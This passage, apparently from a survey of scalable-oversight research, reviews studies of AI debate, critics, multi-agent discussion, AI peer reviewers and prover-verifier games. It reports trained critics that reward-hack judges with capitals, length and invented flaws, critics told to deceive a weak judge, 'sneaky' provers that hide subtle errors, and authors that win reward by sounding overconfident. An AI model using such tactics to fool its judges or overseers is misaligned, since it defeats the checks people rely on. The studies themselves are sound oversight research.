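In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case regardless of guilt. They accept that the critic may even lie, because they discard it after training and keep only the author's first answer, which they want to survive the harshest attack available.

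The actual critics fell short of this ideal. Their replies identified real mistakes, but also used bold type, capitals and emphatic claims that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In early experiments without a length limit, the critic's replies kept getting longer, it won almost every exchange, and the author's accuracy collapsed, because the judge rewarded length rather than substance. The researchers then penalised critiques that ran over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and all three limits gave similar results. The drawback is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to players hacking the judge unless something restrains them.

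A critic that can recognise an error may still fail to change the judge's verdict. In a further test, the researchers used the true answers to train the critic in two ways. It learned reasonably well when rewarded for deciding whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

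Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that had a more troubling result. The author's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse over training. Kenton and colleagues point to task difficulty as a key difference. Wells and colleagues started with a Qwen3 model that could already solve most of their problems and could largely tell good solutions from bad ones. They then held it back by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. DeepMind's model still had a lot of room to improve at both solving and criticising.

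This is plausible, since a critic that has little left to learn about finding real errors may gain more from inventing them. But nobody has tested it by changing only the difficulty. DeepMind's critics misled the judge until the researchers limited the length of the critiques, so the word limits may also explain part of the difference.

In both projects an author could improve while the judge got worse. When DeepMind instructed the critic to deceive the weakened judge, the critic made up errors and the judge believed it, yet the author's accuracy rose about as much as usual. The judge's errors may not matter to a user who sees only the author's answer, but they would matter a great deal to anyone who relied on the judge's verdict to decide whether to trust a claim.

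All of DeepMind's results come from mathematics, where a final answer is right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect that on subjective questions, a judge will find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasion or flattery. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that future experiments on such questions could use a stronger model's verdicts in place of known correct answers. This would show whether debate brings a weaker judge's verdicts closer to the stronger model's, but not whether the stronger model is right.

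### A reward for acceptance

These experiments measure whether the author's answers are right, but not whether its confidence in them is justified. The judge picks a winner without giving a probability, and it isn't instructed to assess the author's confidence. An author loses reward if the judge rejects its answer, but the loss is no larger if the author was certain.

If the author has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the judge never makes a mistake, the author can expect a reward of 0.6 whether it writes "probably" or "certainly". Under the Brier score, as the forecasting tournament calculated it, a claim of 60 per cent would average 0.48 and a claim of 99 per cent would average 0.78, where lower is better. Real judges make mistakes, and if a confident tone wins even a few extra votes, training will encourage it.

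One solution from late in a run without a critic shows how this can go wrong. In the problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and she types the top one whenever she has time. By lunch she has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The author answered 128, adding "Confident" and "I'm right", and the judge accepted it. The author assumed that letter 9 was still to come and that the secretary would type it first. The correct answer is 704, because she may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others.

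A critic could have earned reward by pointing this out. But a critic gains only when the judge thinks the final answer is wrong, so it would have had no reason to object to the boast if the answer had been right by luck. The eyewitness experiments showed that human listeners may punish unfounded confidence even when the claim is true.

DeepMind's rules also discourage the author from admitting ignorance. DeepMind tells the author that every question is solvable and penalizes a solution that lacks a final answer in the required format. This suits competition problems, but in a field with weak feedback, "I don't know" is often the best answer.

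Irving and colleagues anticipated both problems. They wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and can show that the ignorance is justified. They also suggested that when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the other debater had overstated it. DeepMind's experiment includes neither rule. Prover-estimator debate attaches probabilities to claims, but the estimator supplies them, so they don't show how sure the prover is.

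Rewarding debaters for admitting ignorance risks teaching them to argue that nobody can know anything. Irving and colleagues note that people would notice if this happened so often that debate became useless. But people might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and its opponent couldn't prove it.

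## Debates judged by people, by models and by panels

Debate penalises a false claim only if the judge rules against it. In Google DeepMind's debates, the judge was a model marking mathematics. Human judges often already have an opinion, and they may be less strict with the debater who shares it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct judges who start out wrong. They picked ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that the government paid for research into such flights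 and later decided they weren't viable. Someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably choose the false one.

The human judges first said what they believed about the general topic, and about half of them were wrong. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words, then chose and rated their confidence again. Other participants went through consultancy, in which a single copy of the model argued for an assigned statement, true or false, and the judge could ask it questions. The study collected 507 human judgments across five versions of the experiment. Each person judged only one exchange and was told not to look anything up.

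Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The lopsided switching is good evidence that debate helped. The final accuracy is less impressive, because guessing would have produced 50 per cent and the debate group happened to start below that. The two groups also finished only nine points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few people. Judges who held the wrong general belief improved most, from 20 to 44 per cent, but more than half still chose the false statement.

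Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, not significantly better than guessing.

### More confident, and sometimes more accurate

Average confidence rose from 58.2 to 67.9 after a debate and from 57.4 to 73.4 after consultancy. Consultancy, with its single advocate, made people much more confident but no more accurate. The ratings ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so they can't be read as exact probabilities. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy among people who had read a debate, including those who later joined a group discussion, but about a quarter of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more were wrong.

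In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1, the judges' Brier scores were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25, so the debate judges did slightly better than that and the consultancy judges did clearly worse.

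Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant defends a falsehood half the time. Real chatbots are usually right, so people have good reason to defer to them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually but not always correct. Some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it did help when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

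### The same debates before model judges

Model judges gained less from Carro and colleagues' debates. Reading them raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the drop narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, no better than guessing.

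The larger models had little room to improve, since they could already answer most of the questions correctly. Carro and colleagues therefore instructed some judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Two models then improved significantly, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rising from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy did not change significantly, rising slightly when it had started with a true belief and falling slightly when it had started with a false one. These results are hard to interpret, because the instructions told the judge both to argue from its assigned belief and to abandon that belief if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept its assigned belief may just have been following the first instruction.

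Debate lowered the confidence of the models with assigned beliefs by one to eight points, whether or not they became more accurate. It made people more confident, so experiments with model judges may be a poor guide to how debate affects human confidence.

### Panels that vote and panels that talk

A scientific claim normally has more than one judge. In Carro and colleagues' study, panels are the closest thing to a scrutinising community, and the most accurate human panels had members who never met. The researchers afterwards sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Counting each group's votes raised accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Weighting the votes by the judges' confidence raised it from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

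Other participants read the debate and then talked to one another in online chats of two to four people, which lasted between three and ten minutes. Before the chat, 63.0 per cent of them had the right answer. Afterwards 62.2 per cent did, while their average confidence had risen from 65.8 to 71.1. Talking to peers made them more confident but no more accurate, much as listening to a single consultant did. A brief chat among strangers with nothing at stake is very different from discussion within a scientific field, but the result fits the older finding that accountability to an audience can produce conformity.

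Panels of models did worse. Voting brought no significant gain, and panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent.

Panels made up of copies of one model tended to follow the majority, even when it was wrong. In panels of three, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent. Carro and colleagues raise the possibility that falsehoods are more persuasive in such panels, which would count against the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They also note that judges assigned false beliefs may have held them more stubbornly. In one set of three-judge panels, the difference was not significant once the researchers accounted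 for confidence.

Panels that mixed models showed the reverse pattern. With seven judges, correct minorities gave way 11.1 per cent of the time, while wrong minorities gave way 27.8 per cent of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The judges in the mixed panels also played people of different religions, genders and political views, so it isn't clear whether the variety of models or of personas caused the reversal.

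### Models that discuss until they agree

Many researchers have also studied multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. There is no judge, and the group's final answer is usually the one with the most votes. Du and colleagues proposed the method in 2023, and *Minority Sentinel* (2026) credits them with showing that it improved factual accuracy and reasoning. Despite the name, no model has to oppose another, and none gains by exposing an error.

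Much of the improvement from debate between models seems to come from voting. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared five copies of a model that discussed a question with five that only voted, on seven sets of test questions. One small Qwen model averaged 72.1 per cent on its own, 76.9 per cent with voting and 73.8 per cent with the best form of discussion.

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent keeps a tally of support for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the tally. After each round, the agent adds its peers' answers to its own tally. Suppose the right answer has 60 per cent of every agent's tally. The peers will then give, on average, six right answers for every four wrong ones, and adding these leaves the expected share at 60 per cent. One group may drift towards the truth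 and another away from it, but discussion doesn't improve the average. As the tallies grow, each new answer changes an agent's shares less. The model leaves out agents' ability to recognise a good argument, and real discussions can do better if agents have it.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven companies judged whether pieces of code were correct, first alone and then after reading one another's verdicts and reasons. Among the 291 pieces for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, the share with a unanimous verdict rose from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent after a single round, while accuracy changed by less than one point. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous.

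Before the discussion, disagreement among the judges flagged about two-thirds of the panel's errors. The discussion removed this warning, which may be one of the few available in a field with weak feedback. Persuasion was not the main cause, because asking the judges to look again without showing them anyone else's verdict produced about 80 per cent of the same increase in unanimity. A developer who wants to use disagreement as a sign of doubt should therefore record it before the models discuss their verdicts.

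The panel's variety didn't protect it, which makes Carro and colleagues' success with mixed panels look less general. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, help explain why such results conflict. They compared what each agent said to the group with what it answered in a separate private query. In their mathematical model, a correct minority can grow only if agents hide their disagreement less often than a critical rate:

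c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here γ is the net rate at which agents who face open disagreement move to the right answer, and a is the rate at which agents who publicly go along with the majority also adopt its answer in private. If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, a correct minority would die out if agents hid their disagreement more than about 55 per cent of the time, which is the critical rate.

Telling the agents to answer honestly made them speak up more and increased the benefit of discussion, while telling them to value cohesion did the opposite. More capable models aren't necessarily more independent. Models that reason at length before answering often stated their disagreement, but they also adopted the majority's answer in private more readily, and switching off their reasoning improved the group's results.

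*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had abandoned a correct answer after scripted peers all gave the same wrong one. That activity still represented the fact behind their original answer, so their public agreement was poor evidence that the peers had changed what the models represented as true.

Discussion can also inflate confidence. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), stated confidence rose by 10.5 points among agents that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points among those that ended with a right one. The agents that were wrong finished close to 90 per cent confident. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports an extreme case in which copies of one model averaged 98.1 per cent confidence but 14.4 per cent accuracy on hard arithmetic problems.

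According to *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), when at least one peer has the right answer, agents make more helpful changes of answer than harmful ones. But the group's accuracy was 77.35 per cent whether or not the agents could read one another's full reasoning. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that, on disputed questions, the group's majority usually matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly, even if the agents had started with different evidence and positions. Agreement among copies of a model may therefore show little more than which answer the model already favoured.

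### Debaters who use rhetoric

Judged debate keeps the two sides opposed, so it should resist this slide into agreement, but a judge can still respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had two models debate who was guilty in short detective stories. One accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story and were told to invent nothing.

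Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four techniques: repeating an early impression so that it would stick, talking at greater length, using faulty logic or adding professional-sounding jargon. They gave the technique sometimes to the debater accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the opponent, so that they could separate its effect from the advantage of being right.

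The 369 judges each read one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The techniques shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. There is therefore good evidence that the techniques work as a group, but only weak evidence about which ones matter.

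The researchers also tested each rewritten debate on six models and kept it only if it swayed at least one of them towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already persuaded a model, and average rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would select for persuasive rhetoric in a similar way, as happened with DeepMind's critics, which started using bold type and capitals.

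When asked after their verdict, only about 30 per cent of the judges could say which side had used a technique. Those who could were less likely to have sided with that side (48 against 63 per cent). Judges who gave physical evidence as the reason for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Pointing judges towards such evidence might help, but careful readers may simply be more likely both to use it and to reach the right verdict.

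Judges were also right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not have caused this large gap, because the order was fixed within each of the four stories and that side may have gone first in the two easier ones.

### When the judge cannot check the evidence

The strongest results for judged debate come from experiments in which the judge could trust the evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the debaters read a science-fiction story that the judges couldn't see. A program marked every quotation that matched the text. Human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly after a debate, 78 per cent after consultancy and 60 per cent without help. With model judges, verdicts became more accurate when debaters were made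 more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

Khan and colleagues limit their claim to debates with verified evidence. They point out that without the marked quotations, a debater could invent another version of the story and the judge could not detect it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested model judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that some of the benefit in such experiments may come from debaters finding the right passage, which is useful but different from exposing a lie.

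Carro and colleagues gave their judges neither a source text nor verified quotations, which brings their experiment closer to a field where the judge cannot check the debaters' claims. But a judge could sometimes recognise a familiar fact. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater mentioned that Concorde, the British-French airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle that without looking it up. In a dispute about the effects of a new economic policy, the judge may have no such fact to rely on and may be unable to tell a real study from an invented one.

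All of these experiments also used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed them to score the judges. The debaters had either read the source or probably seen the facts in training. If neither debater knows the truth, the one defending it may have no better arguments than its opponent.

None of these human studies used the judges' verdicts to train the debaters. Carro and colleagues' judges sided with the truth 57.6 per cent of the time, 7.6 points more than an even split, and rhetoric moved Liu and colleagues' judges by 8.6 points. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that a debater trained on such verdicts could gain about as much from learning to manipulate the judge as from being right.

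## One critic and no rebuttal

Each extra turn in a debate gives the debaters another chance to sway the judge with rhetoric. It takes less effort to have a critic comment on an answer once and then let the judge decide. If that comment provides most of the benefit, a substitute for peer accountability could look more like a referee's report than a trial.

Researchers first tried this with human judges. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave people model-written critiques of the answers they were checking. People with critiques found more flaws, rated the answers lower and took only slightly longer. Minor flaws made up the largest part of the increase, though people also found more serious ones.

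McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained LLM critics at OpenAI to find mistakes in code. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and evaluators preferred their critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. But they invented bugs too, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

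### A critic that is free to agree

DeepMind's critic lost reward whenever the judge accepted an answer, which created an incentive to invent faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) used a critic that could agree with the author and received no reward whether it agreed or not. A stronger model played both author and critic, and a weaker model from the same family was the judge. The study tested three such pairs of models on 976 programming problems and two pairs on 120 logic puzzles, in which the solver infers the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

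The judge saw the problem and the author's answer, and ruled the answer right or wrong. In this version of consultancy, the author defended an answer it had chosen itself, which makes the condition harder to beat than when researchers assign the author a false answer to defend.

The researchers measured judging quality by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that accepts everything when most answers are right. Let P be the share of accepted answers that are right, and R the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The F1 score for right answers is then:

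F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for accepting right answers and one for rejecting wrong ones. If 60 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 60 per cent but its macro-F1 is 0.375, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

Adding a critic produced gains of 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairs and no measurable gain in the other two. For one of the three, two Qwen models on programming, the gain fell to 7 points under simpler instructions because the judge then did better without a critic. In the three pairs that gained, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. If verdicts serve as rewards, reducing wrong acceptances is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the author to repeat it.

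Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added competition mathematics. These are the macro-F1 scores for each combination of task and models:

| Task | Author and critic / judge | Answer alone | With author's defence | With one critique | With critique and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
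| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

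In the three pairs that had gained on logic and code, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening comment. Rebuttals changed the score by only about one point, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94 to 99 per cent of the time.

In the mathematics rows for the gpt-oss models, the judge scored 0.750 when it saw the answer alone, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate. Debate therefore improved on consultancy but not on showing the judge the answer alone, because the critic only undid the damage that the author's defence had caused.

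A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 could favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges agree more often. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which rose by 8 to 11 points in the same three pairs.

### What the judge does with a critique

Elasky and colleagues concluded that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that, of ten faulty programs, a judge working alone detects six and a critic detects nine. By following the critic, the judge can reject three more. If the critic detects only the same six, following it doesn't help the judge reject any more. In the two pairs that gained nothing on programming, the critic was about as good as the unaided judge. The stronger model in every pair was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough for a gain.

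The judge must also treat criticism as a claim to check. If a critic reports that a program crashes when its input is an empty list, a careful judge traces the program with that input, sees that it correctly returns zero, and dismisses the objection. A careless judge accepts the report without checking it, and rules for the critic because the report is more specific than the author's claim that the program is correct.

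Transcripts suggest that this difference matters. When judges in the three successful pairs reached a correct verdict, they had done their own checking at least 78 per cent of the time, whatever the format. The gpt-oss judge checked 67 to 82 per cent of the time without a critic but only 16 to 31 per cent of the time with one.

These rates leave out the verdicts that judges got wrong, and other figures from Elasky and colleagues make even the successful judges look less independent. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder problems probably explain part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping" the critic. If so, the judge would usually accept a fault that the critic had invented.

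The two conditions also held or failed together in each of the original five pairs, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Five pairs is also a small sample. A program could mark every task, so the results may not carry over to a field with weak feedback. Nobody trained a model on the verdicts, so the results also may not apply to an author that learns to get past its critic.

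### Harsher critics

If one critique provides most of the benefit, a more damaging one might provide more. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested this on 28 questions in programming, logic puzzles and formal proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge then estimated the chance that a solution was right, given each critique. The researchers picked the solutions the judge rated highest, to approximate the effect of training on its approval with less compute. They could strengthen the critic in the same way, by picking the critiques that lowered the judge's estimate most.

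Without a critic, selecting the answers the judge rated highest made the programming answers less accurate. An ordinary critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques added almost no benefit on average, but Gould and colleagues consider it an open question whether this helps, because their samples were too small to detect a modest benefit.

Gould and colleagues found that a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Rebuttals did better here than in Elasky and colleagues' study, perhaps because Gould and colleagues did not let the critic concede. A critic that must attack every answer gives the author more false objections to correct.

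One of the published critiques shows a false objection leading to the right verdict. The programming problem was about random walks, and the critics tested the author's formula on a small case. A walker starts at the middle of three points in a row and moves at random to a neighbouring point until she has visited all three. The formula gives an average of six steps, but the correct average is five. One critic also calculated six and so found no counterexample, and the judge gave the author a 59 per cent chance of being right. Another critic calculated four, and the author's chance fell to zero.

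Gould and colleagues present the calculation of four as a successful counterexample, but the correct average is five, because it takes one step to reach an end and then four more on average to reach the other. Both the formula and the critic's correction are therefore wrong. The judge, which had to answer in one word without reasoning first, accepted a precise but false number.

Selection may also miss what happens over a long training run. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside the author were no better than no critic. An author that trains for long enough can probably learn what a fixed critic overlooks.

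### Critics of scientific papers

Most scientific papers have no definitive list of their errors, so researchers who test AI reviewers often plant errors in papers and count how many the reviewers find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and compared twelve systems.

In astrophysics the researchers' own tool, Skepthical, found the most, 70.6 per cent. It combines several models with software that checks calculations and retrieves cited papers. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1 per cent. The choice of model mattered a great deal. When models were given only a one-sentence request for a referee's report, detection in astrophysics ranged from 60.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 11.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

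Misrepresented sources were the hardest errors to catch in astrophysics. Skepthical, which always retrieves the cited paper, caught 46.7 per cent of them, and no other system caught more than 26.7 per cent. The coding agent Claude Code also had access to the papers but never retrieved one.

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the systems the original papers, without planted errors, to see how often they invented faults. For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of the criticisms were clearly false. Mathematical criticisms were false much more often, at 30 per cent in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning across the leading systems. These rates are uncertain because the researchers used models and software to identify false criticisms, including Skepthical's own mathematics module for the mathematical ones.

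Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Running the same model again found no new errors, but adding different models found more. This suggests that a critic no better than the judge could still help if it noticed different faults. Elasky and colleagues could not have seen this, because they always used a critic and a judge from the same model family.

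All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak had deleted from one paper the details of its preregistration (the public record of a study's plan) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A critic that looks only for false sentences won't find such omissions, and in a field with weak feedback, later events may never expose them.

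Litvak did not measure invented faults. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were sound. Surveys can't settle this either. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) collected 5,834 responses about reviews at AAAI-26, an AI conference. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but a reader who doesn't realize a fault is invented may give the review credit for it.

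The alternative is to have experts check each criticism, which is slow. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists recruited between September 2025 and April 2026 judged whether individual human and AI criticisms of papers in Nature-family journals were correct, significant and well supported.

### After the verdict

A critique can lead a judge to reject a false answer, but it won't change the author's later answers unless somebody uses the verdict in training. Until then, a critic also faces no penalty for inventing a fault.

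Elasky and colleagues hope to train their models with a reward that depends on both roles. The author and critic would gain or lose when they disagreed, and both would lose if they agreed on a wrong answer, which would discourage the critic from letting an error pass. But for that penalty to apply, the judge would have to notice an error that neither had mentioned, and the judges in these experiments mostly followed the critic.

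Criticism can also change an author even if no one rules on whether the author is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger model's answers, and training moves the stronger model towards the answers it gives with the help of good critiques. The stronger model then did better on tests of instruction-following and graduate-level science. The weak model only has to suggest a useful revision, without solving the problem or judging the answer. However, the method must first filter out misleading critiques, so it still depends on some way to tell real faults from invented ones.

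## Verifier models, from proofs to research proposals

A critic advises a judge, who may ignore the advice or follow it without checking. A verifier scores the work, and a developer can use that score as the reward when training the model that wrote it. What the model learns then depends on how well the verifier can check the work, and a formal proof is far easier to check than a plan for research that nobody has carried out.

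### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. The author writes the theorem and each step of its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps before it. If any step doesn't, the kernel rejects the proof. The author's tone and reputation don't affect the result. If training gives a reward of 1 for a proof that passes and 0 for one that fails, a model that submits a confident false proof gets no more reward than one that submits nothing.

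Lean can also check proofs that are too long for anyone to read closely. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Someone who trusts Lean's kernel has to read only the theorem and its definitions, to make sure that they express the Riemann hypothesis.

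That last check matters because Lean proves the statement as coded, even if its author meant something else. Suppose a company wants a proof that its revenue minus its costs is never negative. If the programmer declares both amounts as natural numbers, which can't go below zero, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 and will accept a proof even for a company that loses money. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the company's real profits are never negative. Formal checking also covers only claims that follow from stated definitions and assumptions, so it can't establish that a drug works or that a policy will reduce crime.

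### Solutions that a weaker model can follow

Most mathematical writing is in ordinary language, which the kernel cannot check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained language models at OpenAI to check it. When they trained a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded only correct final answers, it became more accurate, but it also began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, took longer to judge these solutions and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

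The researchers wanted solutions that a much weaker reader could check, so they set up a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a small verifier, which scores how convincing each one is. The prover is a single model with two roles. In its helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role it should write wrong ones that also convince it.

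In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong, so that it learns to score the right ones higher. Then they train the prover against that verifier. The new sneaky solutions become training examples for the next verifier, and the sneaky prover has to find subtler errors to fool it.

The most effective reward compared each solution's score with the average for other attempts at the same problem. When a solution scores above average, the prover in the helpful role gains the difference if its answer is right and loses the difference if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, it gains the difference for a wrong answer and loses it for a right one. In either role, it loses 1 point for any solution that scores no better than average. The helpful prover therefore loses more when a wrong solution scores further above average. This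 penalty resembles what happens to an expert who was persuasive and wrong, but the researchers could apply it only because they knew the right answers.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while a later one might contain a single subtle mistake, such as an equation that misstated a sentence in the problem. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, they could check its work about as well as the original model's, though the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. The contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

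Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, with no assigned roles and no check on the answer. In early rounds, the prover learned to earn high scores with solutions that were mostly wrong. Later verifiers generally took longer to fool, but the researchers found no good evidence that this made the solutions easier for people to judge.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training went well when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have solved both problems.

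Training the helpful prover to write clearly left it less accurate than the model that the researchers had trained only for right answers, a loss they call a "legibility tax". They suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could explain the solution. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* develops this idea by training a "translator" to turn a fixed solver's work into a form that a weaker model can check.

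The game needs known answers to train both the verifier and the prover. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model that learned to write checkable solutions in many fields would keep doing so on problems without known answers. They trained on only one set of school problems, so they could not test this.

### Grading proofs in ordinary language

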